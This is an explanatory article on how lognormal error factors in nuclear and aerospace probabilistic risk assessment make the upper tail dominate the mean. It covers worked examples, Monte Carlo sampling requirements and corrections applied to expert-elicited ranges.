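# Lognormal error factors and how the upper tail sets the mean in rare-event risk estimates

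## Lognormal distributions and error factors in risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a way to estimate how often a complicated engineered system will fail badly when such failures are too rare to count. The analyst breaks the accident into smaller failures, such as a pump that does not start or a valve that stays shut, estimates how likely each one is, and combines the estimates. Because these estimates are uncertain, a careful analyst replaces each one with a probability distribution and carries the distributions through to the result. Atwood, LaChance and colleagues (2003) describe this procedure for nuclear power plants in *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, which they wrote for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors.

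Reactor analysts have often used the lognormal distribution and stated its width as an "error factor". The choice of distribution matters most when the error factor is large. The mean of a wide lognormal is far above its median because improbable, very high values raise the mean, and those values are the hardest to check.

### Chance events and uncertain rates

Take an accident that happens on average once in 10,000 reactor-years, one reactor-year being one reactor running for one year. Inspectors who watch 100 reactors for ten years accumulate 1,000 reactor-years of exposure, written T, and should expect 0.1 accidents. They will of course see a whole number. The usual description of that number is the Poisson model, which applies when events arrive independently of one another at a steady rate λ. It gives the probability of exactly n events as

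P(n) = (λT)ⁿ × e^(−λT) / n!

With λT = 0.1, the chance of no accident is about 90%, the chance of one is about 9%, and the chance of two or more is about 0.5%. Two identical fleets could therefore end the decade with different records. This chance variation would remain even if we knew λ exactly.

Nobody knows λ exactly. If the true rate were ten times higher, the same fleet would still have a 37% chance of a decade without accidents. If it were ten times lower, the chance would be 99%. A record of no accidents is unsurprising in all three cases, so it is only weak evidence for one rate over another. Specialists call chance variation "aleatory" uncertainty and ignorance of the rate "epistemic", or state-of-knowledge, uncertainty. The lognormal distributions in a PRA usually describe epistemic uncertainty by spreading an analyst's belief over the possible values of λ.

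The ignorance is hard to remove. Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, drawing on their work on NASA systems, point out in *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that nobody can measure a failure rate directly. An engineer has to infer it from failures and operating time. Highly reliable parts have few failures, so analysts borrow figures from databases of similar equipment or ask experts.

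### Median, mean and error factor

A percentile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. An analyst who puts the 95th percentile of a rate at 1 in 1,000 reactor-years thinks there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower. The median is the 50th percentile, so the true value is equally likely to be above or below it. The mean is the average of all possible values, weighted by their probabilities.

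A positive quantity has a lognormal distribution if its natural logarithm follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation of that logarithm is written σ (sigma). Adding to a logarithm multiplies the quantity itself, so the lognormal is symmetrical in factors. If the uncertainty about a rate is lognormal, for example, the true rate is as likely to be more than ten times the median as less than a tenth of it.

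The error factor (EF) expresses the same width in a form that is easier to picture. It is the 95th percentile divided by the median. For a lognormal it also equals the median divided by the 5th percentile, and so the square root of the 95th percentile divided by the 5th. The 95th percentile of a normal curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, which gives

EF = exp(1.645σ), or σ = ln(EF) / 1.645

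A median and an error factor together fix the whole distribution, including its mean:

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

The mean exceeds the median because the rate is as likely to be above the median by more than a given factor as below it by more than that factor, but the same factor is a larger amount above the median than below it. A rate ten times the median is nine medians above it, while a rate one-tenth of the median is only 0.9 medians below it. Suppose the accident above has a median rate of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years and an error factor of 10. Then σ is 1.40 and the mean rate is 2.7 in 10,000. Averaging over the uncertainty in the rate gives an expected 0.27 accidents in 1,000 reactor-years, compared with 0.1 if the median is used as the rate.

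Engineers do not always expect this gap between the median and the mean. Britton and colleagues report that the specialists whom PRA analysts consult know the normal distribution well, in which the mean, median and peak coincide. In the lognormal distribution all three differ, and the differences grow with the error factor. In the paper's example, a part has a median rate of 50 failures per million hours. The mean is 62 with an error factor of 3 and 122 with an error factor of 9. Analysts disagree about whether decision-makers should see the median or the mean.

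The error factors that matter most in practice run from 3 to 100. For a median of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years they give these ranges:

| Error factor | σ | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | 95th ÷ 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 30 | 2.07 | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 333 | 900 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |

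Each row is a 90% range, so the analyst allows a 5% chance that the rate is higher than the upper figure. *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA* (Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros, 2010) calls a distribution with an error factor of 10 "quite diffuse". PSA, or probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for PRA. By that standard, an error factor of 100 suggests that the analyst can barely estimate the rate at all.

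### Learning from data and combining failures

An analyst can use Bayes' theorem to update a distribution for λ, called the prior, with new data to get a revised distribution, called the posterior. For each candidate value of λ, the analyst multiplies the prior weight by the Poisson probability of the observed data, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This shifts weight toward the values of λ that make the data more likely. A prior can come from general industry experience. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 1989) noted that analysts used generic component data either directly as the estimate or as a prior to update with a plant's own data. When there are few failures, the choice of prior can strongly affect the posterior.

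Analysts draw a fault tree to relate component failures to accidents. Gates connect the basic events, which are the individual failures at the bottom of the tree, to the top event, which is the outcome whose probability the analyst wants. An AND gate passes a failure upward only if all its inputs fail, and an OR gate does so if any input fails.

Suppose cooling water reaches a reactor through one valve and then through either of two pumps, and each of the three parts fails once in 1,000 demands. The top event, no water, happens if the valve fails OR if both pump A AND pump B fail. If the failures are independent, the AND gate multiplies their probabilities, so both pumps fail once in a million demands. The OR gate combines two events with probabilities p and q to give 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which is very nearly p + q when both are small. The top event therefore has a probability of about 0.001001,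 almost all of it from the valve, so a third pump would add cost but barely reduce the risk.

Multiplying failure probabilities is only right if the failures are independent. The NRC's *Failure Data* (1975), the data appendix to an early and influential reactor risk study, describes a case in which testers found all four of a reactor's low-water sensors out of adjustment at once, after the same person had calibrated them. The study's analysts classed roughly a tenth of the 303 failures they reviewed from 17 plants in 1972 as "common mode", meaning that one cause disabled, or could have disabled, several parts.

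### Why reactor studies adopted the lognormal

The analysts on the Reactor Safety Study, better known by its report number, WASH-1400, wanted results for a population of 100 American reactors, accurate only to within about a factor of ten. They could therefore use whatever failure data they could find from the armed forces, NASA, general industry and the few years of nuclear operation, even when sources disagreed by a factor of ten or a hundred. A conventional reliability engineer would instead look for one accurate failure rate for a part from a particular manufacturer, at a particular voltage and temperature. For each type of component, the WASH-1400 analysts plotted the reported values and chose a range that covered about 90% of them.

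The lognormal suited this way of working. It has two parameters, so a range whose ends are read as the 5th and 95th percentiles determines a unique lognormal. It also suits quantities that are uncertain by orders of magnitude, because a value is as likely to be more than ten times the median as less than a tenth of it. A product of independent lognormals is itself lognormal, with the σ² values added together, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms and a sum of independent normal quantities is normal. Two independent inputs with error factors of 10 therefore give a product with an error factor of about 26. An AND gate needs only a line of arithmetic, but an OR gate is harder because a sum of lognormals is not exactly lognormal.

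The analysts also had some evidence for the lognormal shape, and they justified it most fully for test and repair times. Most jobs ended quickly and a few took much longer, which is the skewed pattern a lognormal produces, and the observed repair times for pumps, valves, diesel generators and instruments agreed with the fitted curves. Pump tests, for example, took between 15 minutes and four hours. Taking these limits as the 5th and 95th percentiles gives a median of one hour, an error factor of 4 and a mean of 1.4 hours, which is the figure the analysts used.

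The lognormal had less support for failure rates. The appendix has lognormal plots for pumps, valves, electrical clutches and diesels, which all fail often enough to leave a record, but none for pipes. For human error, the analysts acknowledged that other studies had found curves that differed in detail, but they kept the lognormal, arguing that the overall results did not depend much on the exact shape. Britton and colleagues cite a 1995 comparison that found the lognormal appropriate for simple components with a single failure mode, but people have since used it much more widely.

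The NRC appendix also states that it made little difference whether a range really covered 90% of the probability, or 85%, or 95%. This is reasonable for the mean of a hundredfold range (an error factor of 10) in an order-of-magnitude study. The mean is 2.7 times the median if the range covers 90%, 3.6 times if it covers 85%, and 2.0 times if it covers 95%. But for a ten-thousandfold range (an error factor of 100), the mean is 167 times the median at 85% coverage and 16 times at 95%. The choice of coverage therefore mattered little at the error factors in use in 1975, but it matters a lot at the widths that analysts use for very obscure events.

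### The error factors in WASH-1400

The error factors in the study's summary tables are nearly all 3, 10 or 30, and the reason is partly clerical. The analysts rounded the ends of each range to the nearest half power of ten, so that every figure began with a 1 or a 3. A range one power of ten wide then has an error factor of about 3, a range two powers wide has 10, and a range three powers wide has about 30. Some typical entries:

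| Failure | Median | 90% range | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump does not start | 10⁻³ per demand | 3×10⁻⁴ to 3×10⁻³ | 3 |
| Diesel generator does not start | 3×10⁻² per demand | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 3 |
| Pump stops while running, normal conditions | 3×10⁻⁵ per hour | 3×10⁻⁶ to 3×10⁻⁴ | 10 |
| Valve ruptures | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 |
| Section of pipe over 3 inches wide ruptures or plugs | 10⁻¹⁰ per hour | 3×10⁻¹² to 3×10⁻⁹ | 30 |

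Most failures to start or to operate on demand have an error factor of 3. Equipment that stops while running, valve ruptures and faulty instruments mostly have an error factor of 10. Pipe ruptures have an error factor of 30, as do serious post-accident leaks at the welds, joints and gaskets of the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor.

The widths have different causes. For instruments, the analysts attributed the wide ranges to the variety of ways in which plants install them, and said that a detailed analysis of one particular system could narrow the bounds. For pipes, they applied one set of rates to both idle safety piping and piping in constant use, and widened the uncertainty to allow for either extreme. A lognormal from this study therefore reflects both differences between plants and gaps in the analysts' knowledge. The analysts treated the distributions as variation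 across the 100 plants, but remarked that a reader could equally take them as Bayesian priors. The curve is the same under either interpretation, but the interpretation affects how a year of data from one plant should change it.

Later practice has not always used the lognormal. An NRC compilation of industry-average figures, based mostly on data from 1998 to 2002, uses gamma distributions for rates and beta distributions for probabilities of failure on demand, and the agency uses these in its standard plant risk models. One argument against the lognormal is that, as Kelly and colleagues note, it has no upper limit, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1. For a pump with a median failure probability of 10⁻³ and an error factor of 3, the weight above 1 is negligible. For an event with a median probability of 0.1 and an error factor of 30, it is about 13%.

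## Calculating how much of the mean comes from the upper tail

The mean of a lognormal distribution is median × exp(σ²/2), but this formula does not show which values contribute most to the mean. The mean could exceed the median because of a broad band of moderately high rates, which an expert may have some sense of, or because of a few extreme rates that nobody has considered. An analyst can distinguish these cases by calculating the tail share, the fraction of the mean contributed by values above the 95th percentile. For a lognormal, the tail share depends only on the error factor.

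### Weighting each value by its size

The mean is the sum of each possible rate multiplied by its probability. Suppose an analyst gives a 25% chance to a rate of 0.0001 a year, 50% to 0.001 and 25% to 0.01. The products are 0.000025, 0.0005 and 0.0025, which add up to about 0.003. The highest rate has a quarter of the probability but accounts for 83% of the mean.

The same bookkeeping works for a lognormal, where the possible rates form a continuous range. Write y for the logarithm of the rate and m for the logarithm of the median. The probability curve for y is a normal curve, proportional to

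exp(−(y − m)² / 2σ²)

The rate itself is e^y, so weighting each value by its size means multiplying this curve by e^y. The exponent becomes y − (y − m)²/2σ², and completing the square turns it into

−(y − (m + σ²))² / 2σ² + (m + σ²/2)

The part containing y describes another normal curve with the same σ, centred on m + σ². The rest gives the constant factor exp(m + σ²/2), which is the mean, so the same algebra proves that formula. The contributions to the mean of a lognormal therefore form a second lognormal with the same σ and a median exp(σ²) times as high.

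*Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010), a mathematical paper on distributions weighted by their own values, derives this result in a way that makes the shift easier to picture. The rate starts at the median, and a fair coin is tossed n times. Each "up" multiplies the rate by exp(σ/√n), and each "down" divides it by the same factor. For large n the final rate is very nearly lognormal. Weighting each sequence of tosses by its final rate has the same effect as biasing the coin so that it lands up with probability of about 1/2 + σ/(2√n). On average there are then σ√n more ups than downs. Each extra up adds σ/√n to the logarithm of the rate, so the total shift is σ².

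The tail share follows from comparing the two curves. The pth percentile of the original distribution lies z_p standard deviations above its centre, where z_p is the normal quantile: 1.645 for the 95th percentile and 2.326 for the 99th. The centre of the weighted curve is σ² higher, which is σ standard deviations. The same point therefore lies only z_p − σ standard deviations above the new centre, and the share of the mean above it is

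tail share = Φ(σ − z_p)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal quantity falls below x. If σ is zero, the formula gives Φ(−1.645), or 5%: without any spread, the top 5% of the probability supplies 5% of the mean.

Economists use this relation to study income. The Lorenz curve plots the share of all income that goes to the poorest fraction p of a population. For lognormal incomes, *Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data* (2019) gives that share as Φ(z_p − σ), so the tail share is 1 − Φ(z_p − σ). *Measuring social inequality with quantitative methodology* (2014) derives the same curve independently. The curve is also called the first normalized incomplete moment, a name that Butler and McDonald used in 1989 and that appears in the title of *Alternative statistical inference for the first normalized incomplete moment* (2025). In a risk estimate, slices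 of probability replace people, and each slice's contribution to the mean replaces income.

### The tail share at common error factors

Putting z = 1.645 into the formula gives the tail share for each error factor. The last column gives the percentile at which the mean falls.

| Error factor | σ | Mean ÷ median | Tail share (above the 95th percentile) | Percentile of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
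| 3 | 0.67 | 1.25 | 16% | 63rd |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.7 | 40% | 76th |
| 30 | 2.07 | 8.5 | 66% | 85th |
| 100 | 2.80 | 50 | 88% | 92nd |

The tail share reaches one half when σ equals 1.645, which corresponds to an error factor of 15. At an error factor of 3, most of the mean comes from values inside the analyst's 90% range, while at an error factor of 30, two-thirds comes from values above that range.

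The upper tail is itself uneven. At the larger error factors, much of its contribution comes from the top 1% or even the top 0.1% of the probability:

| Error factor | From the lower half of the distribution | From the top 1% | From the top 0.1% | Half the mean comes from values above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 5% | 0.8% | 1.6 × median |
| 10 | 8% | 18% | 5% | 7 × median |
| 30 | 2% | 40% | 15% | 72 × median |
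| 100 | 0.3% | 68% | 39% | 2,500 × median |

At an error factor of 100, the 95th percentile is 100 times the median, but half the mean comes from values more than 2,500 times the median. Those values are more than 25 times the 95th percentile, so an analyst who carefully checks the 95th percentile is still not examining the values that contribute most to the mean.

The same concentration occurs in electronics. In *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables*, Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou study the current that leaks through very thin insulating layers. Small variations in a layer's thickness produce large, lognormally distributed variations in current, so a few thin spots can carry most of it. Without any adjustment, their formula for the share of the current carried by the largest values matched other researchers' simulations of leaking transistors at a σ of about 2.3,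 which is an error factor of about 44. For σ below about 0.25, every part of the distribution contributes roughly in proportion to its probability.

Romeo and colleagues also point out that a plot of each value times its probability density peaks at the original median, however wide the distribution is. This is correct on a linear axis, but it can mislead because most of the area lies to the right of the peak, in a low and very long tail. On a logarithmic axis, the contributions to the mean form a bell curve that peaks at exp(σ²) times the median.

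### A worked case

Take an accident with a median rate of 0.001 a year and an error factor of 10. The 95th percentile is 0.01 a year.

Since σ is 1.40, σ² is 1.96 and the mean is 0.001 × exp(0.98) = 0.00266 a year. The logarithm of the median is −6.91. The weighted curve is centred 1.96 higher, at −4.95, which corresponds to a rate of 0.0071 a year. The logarithm of the 95th percentile is −4.61, which is 0.34, or 0.245 standard deviations, above the centre of the weighted curve. A normal curve has 40% of its area above that point, so the upper tail contributes about 0.00107 of the 0.00266, and the remaining 95% of the probability contributes 0.00159. The average rate within the upper tail is 0.00107/0.05, or 0.021 a year, more than twice the 95th percentile.

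If a colleague agrees about the median but prefers an error factor of 30, σ rises to 2.07 and σ² to 4.28. The mean becomes 0.001 × exp(2.14) = 0.0085 a year, 3.2 times as high as before. The weighted curve is now centred at 0.072, well above the 95th percentile of 0.03. The upper tail contributes 0.0056 to the mean and everything below it contributes 0.0029. Nearly four-fifths of the increase in the mean comes from the upper tail.

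Both analysts put the median accident rate at once in 1,000 years. An error factor of 10 gives a mean rate of about once in 375 years, and an error factor of 30 gives about once in 118. Few people could defend choosing 30 over 10 for an event that nobody has seen, so a difference this large can easily arise from habit.

The result depends on which number stays fixed. Britton and colleagues report that aerospace analysts typically treat a supplier's figure as the mean and then widen the distribution around it. With the mean fixed, raising the error factor from 10 to 30 lowers the median by a factor of 3.2. The upper tail's share of the mean at an error factor of 30 is still 66%, because it depends only on σ. For a fixed mean of 0.001, the 95th percentile rises from 0.0024 at an error factor of 3 to a maximum of 0.0039 at 15, then falls to 0.0020 at 100. Beyond 15, an analyst who declares more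 uncertainty around the same mean therefore reports a lower 95th percentile. Britton and colleagues call fixing the mean "non-conservative", meaning that it errs on the side of understating risk.

### Where the mean falls among the percentiles

The logarithm of the mean is σ²/2 above the logarithm of the median, or σ/2 standard deviations, so the mean is at percentile Φ(σ/2). Under the analyst's distribution, the true rate has a 76% chance of being below the mean at an error factor of 10 and a 92% chance at an error factor of 100.

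The mean equals the 95th percentile when σ/2 is 1.645, which corresponds to a σ of 3.29 and an error factor of about 224. For any wider lognormal, the mean lies outside the analyst's 90% range, so a chart that draws this range as a bar will show the marker for the mean beyond the end of the bar. This is correct, although it looks like a mistake.

The same calculation gives the share of the mean that comes from values above the mean, Φ(σ − σ/2), which is again Φ(σ/2). At an error factor of 10, values above the mean have 24% of the probability and contribute 76% of the mean. At an error factor of 100, they have 8% of the probability and contribute 92% of the mean.

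Deng (2018), in *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis*, says that analysts often prefer the mean to the median when they compare a risk with a safety limit, partly because the mean sits at a high percentile. This makes some sense, since the mean rises as the analyst admits more uncertainty. But the margin it provides varies widely. A mean at the 63rd percentile is only a little more cautious than the median, while one at the 92nd is close to a worst case, and a results table labels both as the mean.

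### Why simulated means are unreliable

For a single lognormal, the formula gives the exact mean. Analysts need simulation when they combine many distributions, and they usually use Monte Carlo sampling. The computer draws a random value from each distribution, calculates the result, repeats this many times and averages the results. A single lognormal is a useful test of the method because its exact mean is known.

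The average of n draws differs from the true mean by an amount whose typical size is the standard error. It equals the standard deviation of one draw divided by √n. For a lognormal the standard deviation is √(exp(σ²) − 1) times the mean, so a standard error of 10% of the mean requires

n = (exp(σ²) − 1) / 0.01

The exponential makes the number of draws needed to estimate the mean grow very quickly. The table compares it with the number needed to estimate the 95th percentile with the same 10% standard error, using the standard large-sample formula for percentiles.

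| Error factor | Standard deviation ÷ mean | Draws for the mean | Draws for the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 60 | 200 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 600 | 900 |
| 30 | 8.4 | 7,000 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 50 | 250,000 | 3,500 |

Deng, of the Nuclear Power Institute of China, set a tighter target, a 90% confidence interval whose full width is 2% of the mean. That takes about 170,000 draws at an error factor of 10 and 16,500 at an error factor of 3. Making the mean ten times smaller did not change the number of draws, because only the error factor matters. He also found that the 95th percentile needed more draws than the mean, about 237,000 at an error factor of 10 and 54,000 at 3, and presented this as a general conclusion. It holds at the error factors he tried, but above an error factor of about 13 the mean needs more draws than the percentile, and at 100 it needs about 70 times as many.

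An industry guide that Deng cites recommends 25,000 draws. He calculates that this gives a 90% interval about 5% wide at an error factor of 10. At an error factor of 100, the standard error with 25,000 draws would be about 32% of the mean.

The errors are also lopsided. At an error factor of 100, the top 0.1% of the probability supplies 39% of the mean, and a run of 1,000 draws has a 37% chance of including no draw from it. Runs that miss it come out 39% too low on average. The run also has roughly a 10% chance of including at least one draw from the top 0.01%, and one such draw is large enough to add two-thirds of the true mean to the average by itself. Over many runs the high and low errors cancel, so the method is statistically unbiased, but an analyst who does one short run will usually get a figure that is too low.

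The same runs tend to look more precise than they are. Analysts normally estimate the standard error from the draws, as in Deng's procedure. For 1,000 draws at an error factor of 100, the true standard error is about 160% of the mean, but a run that misses the top 0.1% of the distribution will typically give an estimate of about 20%, because that top 0.1% contributes nearly all of the variance. A stable average and a small estimated error are therefore weak evidence of convergence when the distribution is this wide. Comparing the largest draw with the total is more informative. If one draw out of thousands makes up a tenth of the sum, the average has not settled.

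Romeo and colleagues describe how sums of random draws behave as a distribution widens. In a narrow distribution, three random draws are all close to the mean, so their sum is close to three times the mean. In a very wide one, the largest of the three usually makes up most of the sum. Because a lognormal has a finite mean and variance, averages eventually converge to the mean, but only after what Romeo and colleagues call "surprisingly large" numbers of draws.

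Collier and Reistle (2024), in *Accounting for Point Estimate Uncertainty in Space Systems Reliability & Risk Analysis*, give a small example from NASA. They sampled a lognormal with a mean of 0.10 and an error factor of 5:

| Draws | Simulated mean | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1215 | 21.5% too high |
| 100 | 0.0917 | 8.3% too low |
| 1,000 | 0.0970 | 3.0% too low |
| 10,000 | 0.0986 | 1.4% too low |
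| 20,000 | 0.0990 | 1.0% too low |

Four of the five averages are too low, but this is only slight evidence of lopsidedness. Every error is about one standard error or less, and at an error factor of 5 a run of 100 draws comes out low only a little more than half the time. The example is better evidence that the average converges slowly even at a moderate width. Collier and Reistle recommend more replications, which takes little computation at an error factor of 5 but a lot at 100.

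### The limits of the calculation

The tail-share formula is exact for a lognormal, but its result doesn't depend on how well a lognormal describes what anyone knows. When an analyst assumes a lognormal and supplies a median and a 95th percentile, those choices also fix the curve above the 95th percentile, although nobody discussed that part. A tail share of 88% means that 88% of the reported mean comes from that part of the curve, which may still be right.

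Whatever the shape of the tail, values above the 95th percentile contribute at least 5% of the 95th percentile's value to the mean. With an error factor of 100, that minimum is 5 times the median. The part of the lognormal below the 95th percentile contributes another 6, so the mean is at least 11 times the median, compared with 50 for the full lognormal. With an error factor of 10, the mean is at least 2.1 times the median, compared with 2.7 for the full lognormal. The analyst adds the difference by assuming that the lognormal shape continues above the 95th percentile. Another tail shape that fits the same median and 95th percentile would add a different amount.

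A small tail share does not by itself show that the mean is accurate. If an analyst uses an error factor of 3 where 30 is appropriate, and the median is right, the calculated tail share will be 16% and the mean will be too low by a factor of nearly 7.

The analyst can at least use the formula to find which values to examine. With a median of 0.001 accidents a year and an error factor of 100, the mean is 0.05 a year, and half of it comes from rates above 2.5 a year. For most kinds of accident, one year without an accident would be strong evidence against rates that high.

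## Choosing an error factor and a tail from expert judgement

The tail share depends only on the error factor, which usually comes from expert judgement. An expert on a rare failure typically supplies one number, or at most a middle value and two bounds. To turn these into a distribution and calculate its mean, the analyst must decide which feature of the distribution the middle value represents, how much to widen the range for overconfidence, what shape to give the part above the upper bound, and how to average the estimates of experts who disagree. At large error factors, any one of these decisions can change the mean by a factor of ten.

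### Which number to hold fixed

If the supplier of the part in the earlier example gives only the figure of 50 failures per million hours, the analyst must choose an error factor and decide whether 50 is the mean, the median or the mode (the peak of the probability curve). Britton and colleagues worked out all three cases. Rates in the table are in failures per million hours.

| Feature held at 50 | Error factor | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
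|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 13 | 40 | 50 | 120 |
| Mean | 9 | 2.3 | 20 | 50 | 184 |
| Median | 3 | 17 | 50 | 62 | 150 |
| Median | 9 | 5.6 | 50 | 122 | 450 |
| Mode | 3 | 26 | 78 | 98 | 234 |
| Mode | 9 | 33 | 298 | 727 | 2,680 |

With an error factor of 9, an estimate of 50 gives a mean of 50, 122 or 727, depending on whether the analyst treats it as the mean, the median or the mode. An analyst who raises the error factor from 3 to 9 is expressing only more uncertainty, but the change also roughly doubles the mean if the median is fixed, or halves the median if the mean is fixed.

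The choice of error factor and tail can reverse a design decision. In a hypothetical case, Britton and colleagues compare a proven single part, with a mean rate of 50 and an error factor of 3, with a redundant pair. The pair's halves have estimated rates of 150 and 200, with error factors of 6 and 9. A single cause may disable both halves, and the analysts put the fraction of failures with a shared cause between 0.1 and 0.4, with an average of about 0.23. Both halves are so unlikely to fail independently within the eight-hour mission that shared causes account for nearly all the pair's risk.

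We can roughly estimate the pair's failure rate by applying this fraction to the better half of the pair. If 150 is a mean, the pair fails at a mean rate of about 35, which is lower than the proven part's rate. If 150 is a median, the mean for that half is 271 and the pair fails at about 62, which is higher than the proven part's rate.

Britton and colleagues recommend fixing the median by default, and say that analysts who fix the mean often lack a strong reason. This advice is sensible for a number based on expert judgement, but less convincing for one based on a large pool of similar parts. Total failures divided by total operating hours estimates the average rate across the pool, which is a mean, and an analyst who widens the distribution to allow for differences between parts should keep that mean fixed. Some experts give a "most likely" value, and if they think in powers of ten, they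 probably mean the peak on a logarithmic scale, which for a lognormal is the median. The surest way to get a median is to ask the expert for a value that the true rate is equally likely to be above or below.

### Widening the range for overconfidence

People who give a 90% range usually make it too narrow. According to Britton and colleagues, experts asked for the 5th and 95th percentiles tend to give values closer to the 25th and 75th, especially for rare events. To allow for this, several reactor plant studies done soon after WASH-1400 kept its ranges but assumed that they covered less than 90% of the probability.

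Martz (1984) examined this practice in *On Broadening Failure Rate Distributions in PRA Uncertainty Analyses*. WASH-1400 treated the ends of the range as the 5th and 95th percentiles. The popular correction treated them as the 20th and 80th.

The expert's three numbers stay the same, but σ must grow by a factor of 1.95 for the curve to pass through the upper one. This is because the 80th percentile of a normal curve is only 0.842 standard deviations above the centre, compared with 1.645 for the 95th. The mean depends on σ², which grows by a factor of 3.8. A stated error factor of 10 becomes 90, and the mean rises from 2.7 to 42 times the median. The table gives the mean as a multiple of the median for three stated error factors and different assumptions about how much probability the expert's range actually covers.

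| Probability inside the expert's range | Stated error factor 3 | Stated error factor 10 | Stated error factor 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (as stated) | 1.25 | 2.7 | 8.5 |
| 76% (α = 12%) | 1.5 | 6.8 | 66 |
| 60% (α = 20%) | 2.3 | 42 | 3,500 |
| 50% (α = 25%) | 3.8 | 340 | 330,000 |

An analyst who widens a range out of modesty therefore raises the estimated mean, because probability moved above the upper bound adds far more to it than probability moved below the lower bound subtracts. Part of the increase is justified, because if true rates exceed experts' upper bounds 20% of the time rather than 5%, accidents will be more frequent on average than the stated ranges imply. But an increase from 8.5 to 3,500 comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the far tail.

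Martz thought the popular correction was usually too strong. He proposed an empirical Bayes model, which estimates a prior from data, to work out how much the experts really differed from one another when their figures were biased. In one case, the popular method gave a curve more than a hundred times as broad as his. In another, the most he could justify was raising α from 5% to 12%. With a stated error factor of 10, using 20% instead of 12% raises the mean by a factor of six. Apostolakis took up the subject the next year in *The Broadening of Failure Rate Distributions in Risk Analysis: How Good Are the Experts?* (1985).

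The NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008) tested these corrections on the answers of a real panel. The agency wanted to know how often reactor pipes break badly enough to drain the cooling water, called a loss-of-coolant accident. Analysts asked twelve specialists about six sizes of leak in two types of reactor. For each quantity, a specialist gave a middle value with a 50% chance that the truth was higher, plus a lower and an upper bound, each with a 5% chance that the truth lay beyond it. The analysts asked for ratios to well-studied base cases to avoid asking directly for tiny probabilities. The panel's typical error factor above the median rose from about 5 for small leaks to about 30 for the largest.

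The analysts cited research in which nominal 90% ranges contained the true value between 30% and 70% of the time. That research does little to narrow the estimate of the mean, because for a stated error factor of 10, the mean of a full lognormal is 12 times the median if the range covers 70%, and 57 million times the median if it covers 30%.

The analysts first treated every specialist's 90% ranges as 50% ranges. Some means then rose above the 95th percentile, which happens in a full lognormal whenever the stated error factor exceeds about 9. For leaks of more than 5,000 gallons a minute in pressurized-water reactors, six of the nine specialists ended up with means above 1 in 1,000 per reactor per year, and three with means above 1 in 100. At 1 in 100, a fleet of 100 reactors would average one such leak a year, but no leak of that size had ever occurred. The specialists had given no reasons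 that supported such numbers. Treating the ranges as 60% ranges, which is the same as the old α of 20%, also gave results that conflicted with the operating record.

The method they finally used makes a milder correction. For each leak size, they calculated the panel's typical error factor, raised any narrower one to that level and left the wider ones alone. This raised the group means by 10% to 90%. Usefully, the correction grows with leak size, as the panel's uncertainty did. The method also assumes that the panel as a whole was about as uncertain as it should have been, which cannot be checked from the panel's answers.

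Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, doubted that any correction for overconfidence was necessary. He noted that the research is inconsistent. Some of it suggests that asking for ratios reduces overconfidence, and that people who know both the subject and how to estimate probabilities are not overconfident. The panel had been overconfident on practice questions from an almanac, but he argued that this did not prove they would be overconfident about pipes.

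### Three tails through the same three points

Even with the range settled, the analyst still has to choose a shape for the tail. Take a median and an error factor, and draw three distributions that share the same 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles:

- The logarithm of the rate is uniform, so every power of ten within fixed limits is equally likely and nothing lies beyond them.
- The logarithm is normal, as before.
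- The logarithm has exponential tails, so each further step away from the median, on the logarithmic scale, reduces the remaining probability by the same proportion.

The three percentiles alone give no basis for choosing among these distributions, which diverge quickly above the 95th percentile. The table shows values for an error factor of 30, as multiples of the median.

| | Uniform logarithm | Normal logarithm | Exponential tails |
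|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 99th percentile | 41 | 123 | 323 |
| 99.9th percentile | 43 | 600 | 9,700 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 8.5 | infinite |

The mean of the first distribution is sinh(L)/L times the median, where L = ln(EF)/0.9 is the distance from the centre to either end of the logarithmic range. The mean of the third, which has exponential tails, is 1/(1 − b²) times the median, where b = log₁₀(EF), provided that b is less than 1. At an error factor of 3, the means of the three distributions are 1.27, 1.25 and 1.29 times the median, so the shape hardly matters. At 9, the third distribution's mean is 11 times the median, compared with 2.4 for the lognormal. At 10, b reaches 1 and the third distribution's mean is infinite.

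The reason is easiest to see at an error factor of exactly 10. With exponential tails, the chance that the rate exceeds the median by more than a factor r is then 1/(2r). Each successive tenfold range of rates above the median is a tenth as likely as the one before, but its rates are ten times as high. Each range therefore adds the same amount to the mean, about 1.15 times the median, so the mean is infinite.

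If the quantity is a probability, an analyst can make the mean finite by replacing every value above 1 with 1. The result then depends heavily on the median. With an error factor of 30 and a median probability of 1 in 1,000, the exponential-tailed mean is 14 times the median, compared with 8 times for the lognormal. With a median of 1 in a million, the exponential-tailed mean is 133 times the median. The expert is equally unsure in both cases, but the second median is three more powers of ten below the limit of 1, so the tail extends further before it is cut off.

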